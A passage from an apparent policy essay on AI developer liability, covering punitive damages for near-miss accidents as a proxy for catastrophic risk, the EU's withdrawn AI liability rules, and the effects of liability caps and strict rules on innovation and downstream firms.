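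Suppose the same weakness in the model also has a 5% chance each year of causing an accident that does 10 million of harm. If a court added 1.8 billion in punitive damages for that accident, the developer's expected costs would rise by 90 million a year. The developer would have as much reason to fix the weakness as one that could pay for the catastrophe.

The calculation assumes that fixing the weakness reduces both risks. If a developer could prevent the smaller accident without making the catastrophe less likely, it would avoid the damages and leave the larger danger in place. Weil would therefore factor in how closely the two risks are connected. A court might find that hard to estimate for a disaster that has never happened. A catastrophe might also come without any smaller accident first.

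American law is another obstacle. Courts usually award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, a condition Weil would drop. The US Supreme Court also held in 2003 that the Constitution will seldom allow punitive damages of ten or more times the victim's loss, and in this example they are 180 times the loss.

### Objections to wider liability

The European Commission proposed separate liability rules for AI in 2022 and withdrew them in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law. Members of the European Parliament argued over the withdrawal in October 2026 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). Socialists and Greens wanted AI companies to be liable for harm as other manufacturers are. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, replied that the EU's AI Act already provides enough rules.

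Liability can deter useful inventions because inventors rarely receive all the benefits of what they create. Suppose an AI product does 12,000 of harm a year, earns its developer 10,000 and gives its users another 15,000 of benefits. Society gains 13,000, but the developer would withdraw the product if it had to pay for all the harm. A government could keep the product available by subsidizing it, rather than leaving victims to bear the cost. The recitals to the European Union's Directive predict that clear rules on compensation will encourage people to adopt AI. Among other concessions to developers, the Directive exempts open-source software that nobody supplies commercially.

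Another objection is that strict rules can punish firms that could not have prevented the harm. This is partly answered by letting a firm that pays the victim recover the money from whoever was at fault, but liability caps limit how much it can recover. Suppose a small manufacturer builds a product on a large AI company's model and pays 3,000 a year for access. A defect in the model does 500,000 of damage to someone's home. The manufacturer has to pay the homeowner, but under a cap of one year's fees it can recover only 3,000. The law has protected the homeowner by moving the loss to the manufacturer, which did nothing wrong, although it did choose its supplier and could have insured or asked for a higher cap. If the manufacturer cannot pay, the homeowner can claim directly against the AI company.

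Companies will also pass some of the cost on to their customers. A contractor fully liable to the neighbours might charge up to 17,200 a year more. But the neighbours already lose that much on average under the cap, so the higher fee would move the cost to the people who use the cold store. Full liability would also give the contractor a reason to take the precaution. Geistfeld's objection to compulsory insurance applies here too if lawsuits cost more than the extra care is worth. Even then, the neighbours would be better off, because they would no longer bear losses from a contract they had no part in.
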